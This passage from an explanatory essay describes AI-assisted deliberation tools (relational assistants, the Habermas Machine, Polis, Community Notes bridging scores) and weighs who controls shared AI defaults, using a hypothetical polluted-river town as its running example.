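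Advising people to be considerate was less effective. In May 2026 the researchers ran 20 more sessions with 154 people, who saw the same advice on screen but got no suggested messages. They wrote somewhat more positively than people without help, but their groups didn't become more mixed. Because these sessions took place nearly a year after the others, the comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups.

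Users do lose some control over their own voice with this design. The relational assistant wrote 37% of the messages in its sessions, and people who used suggestions from it or from the individual assistant nearly always sent them unchanged. A quarter of participants with the relational assistant never used it. In ordinary life, it would also need to know or guess what the other people think, which they might not want to reveal. Huq and colleagues add that more mixing isn't always good, for instance if it exposes someone to harassment.

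The conversations were short and anonymous, and the participants did not have to do anything together afterwards. In the river town, a relational assistant might keep an angler and a plant worker talking for longer, which would help each learn what the other knows. That would not necessarily lead them to pay for a water test together.

### Writing a statement that a group can accept

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, aims to produce something a group can agree on. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), which reports experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. In a typical experiment, about five people discussed a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the machine worked as follows:

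1. Each person writes an opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. Software treats the predicted rankings as votes and picks the drafts that do best.
5. The group members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system drafts new versions using the criticisms, and the group votes again.

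The third step uses a model of each person's preferences, much like the personalised reward models that fit answers to individual users. Kirk and colleagues describe an earlier system by Bakker and others that also combined predictions about individuals to find a consensus. The technology behind steerable assistants can therefore help people find common ground, depending on how developers use the predictions.

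Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. The mediators were other participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than professional mediators. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points, and Tessler and colleagues got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. Huq and colleagues point out that people who only read each other's opinions didn't converge in the same way. The final statements also gave some weight to dissenting views.

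This design helps create common knowledge within the group, because members learn that the others have seen and voted on the same text. They keep most of their control, since they write their own opinions and can reject the result. But the machine doesn't check facts, so if all five people wrongly believe that the river is safe, it can help them write a statement that is well written but repeats the error. Members also communicate only through the machine, so they miss the direct contact that Lazar and Cuéllar consider the valuable part of democracy.

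In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried a simpler method on a much larger scale. They used Polis, a website where people submit short proposals and vote on each other's, and AI tools summarised the results. Residents submitted about 4,000 ideas, and at least 80% of those who voted agreed on more than 2,000 of them. Participants were self-selected, and they may have agreed most easily on ideas that required little of anyone. Still, the results gave residents a public list of things their neighbours also wanted, which separate private conversations could not have provided.

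### Showing which communities agree

Glen Weyl, Luke Thorburn, Audrey Tang and colleagues propose a more permanent arrangement in *Prosocial Media* (2025). A platform would identify communities from declared memberships or shared attitudes, and label posts to show how those communities receive them. People who usually disagree approve of a bridging post, while balancing content fairly represents the different sides of a community. Users could still have their own feeds, but the labels would show them which claims other people accept. Someone reading about the river might see that both anglers and plant workers accept the test results, while only the anglers want the plant to close.

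The proposal addresses common knowledge and, to a lesser extent, the shared agenda. A similar idea already operates in Community Notes on X, where volunteers write corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. The software looks for notes that raters with different outlooks find helpful. In simplified form, it predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

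Here *μ* is the overall average, *iᵤ* is how generous the rater is, and the product of the two *f* terms is how well the note fits the rater's outlook. The remaining term, *iₙ*, is the note's appeal across outlooks. It typically has to reach about 0.4 before everyone sees the note.

For example, suppose *μ* is 0.2, *f* is 1 for raters on the right and −1 for those on the left, and all raters are of average generosity. A partisan note with an *f* of 0.3 and a general appeal of 0.1 gets 0.6 from the right and 0 from the left. If 90% of the raters are on the right, the note averages 0.54, but it doesn't appear because its general appeal is still only 0.1. A large majority on one side therefore isn't enough to get a note shown.

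In a 2025 study, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that posts got about 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared on them than they otherwise would have. But most proposed notes never appear, often because raters with different outlooks don't agree or too few people rate them. The study concerns the spread of misleading posts, so it doesn't show that labels would help people organise.

Labels for whole communities also have drawbacks. The platform has to assign people to communities, and a plant worker who also fishes may not want software to decide which side their opinion represents. Weyl and colleagues reduce this problem by letting people belong to several overlapping communities. They also let users and communities pay to increase the weight of content they value, with subsidies for groups that lack money. If the subsidies were too small, the plant's owner could buy more influence than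 the anglers over what the town sees.

### Who decides what everyone gets

All of these designs give someone power over the part that people share, so a remedy for fragmentation could become a means of central control. A developer sets the minimum variety, an operator chooses the question for the Habermas Machine, and a platform defines the communities. Kirk and colleagues recognise that a limit set by the provider of a widely used model affects every app built on that model and every user of those apps, and they call this both an opportunity and a threat.

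The town's case shows how this changes the risk. Suppose each resident's assistant has a 30% chance of mentioning the pollution, independently of the others. About 300 of the 1,000 residents will hear of it. If everyone instead gets the same notice, and its editor has a 30% chance of including the pollution, the average is still 300, but the actual number will be either 1,000 or zero. If the plant's owner persuades the editor to leave the pollution out, no assistant will happen to mention it.

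Governments could use the shared part too. Kirk and colleagues' first tier depends on each country's law, and OpenAI bans customisation that overrides higher principles but makes an exception for local versions that have to comply with the law. A government that outlawed criticism of the plant might therefore be able to remove that criticism from everyone's answers at once. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes of this kind in ChatGPT, which would help residents notice the removal but wouldn't restore the information.

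Leaving out a shared part doesn't remove central power, because a few people already shape the defaults. Kirk and colleagues report that five contractors supplied half of the human feedback used to train one early project, and about 20 people supplied 80% in another. Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. The objection that one company would write a common notice also applies to a common model that one company trained.

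The danger therefore depends a good deal on who can change the rules. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". It made some changes in September 2025 after collecting public input, but it kept the final decision. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's document doesn't specify who is in charge of changing it or who must approve changes. He also thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, because it will need many corrections. Gârbacea suggests setting the limits through open deliberation that people can contest, and having independent auditors examine the systems.

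Making the shared part optional would also limit its power, but might still leave it useful. If 20% of residents switch the notice off and the rest act on it, someone with Maya's payoffs who knows this can expect 30 × 0.8 − 20 = 4 from going to the council. Going remains worthwhile for that person as long as less than a third of the town opts out. People can also move to another assistant or run an open model, which makes limits harder to enforce but also makes it harder for one company to control what everyone hears.

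Competition between notices would weaken an editor's power further, but it could make coordination harder. If half the town reads each notice and only one covers the river, a reader who hears about it can expect 30 × 0.5 − 20 = −5 from going to the council. The editors could avoid this by agreeing to carry each other's main items. If each editor independently has a 30% chance of including the river, the chance that everyone hears about it then rises to 51%. Lists would get longer, and false alarms would spread just as easily, but the plant's owner would have to persuade both editors to leave the river out.
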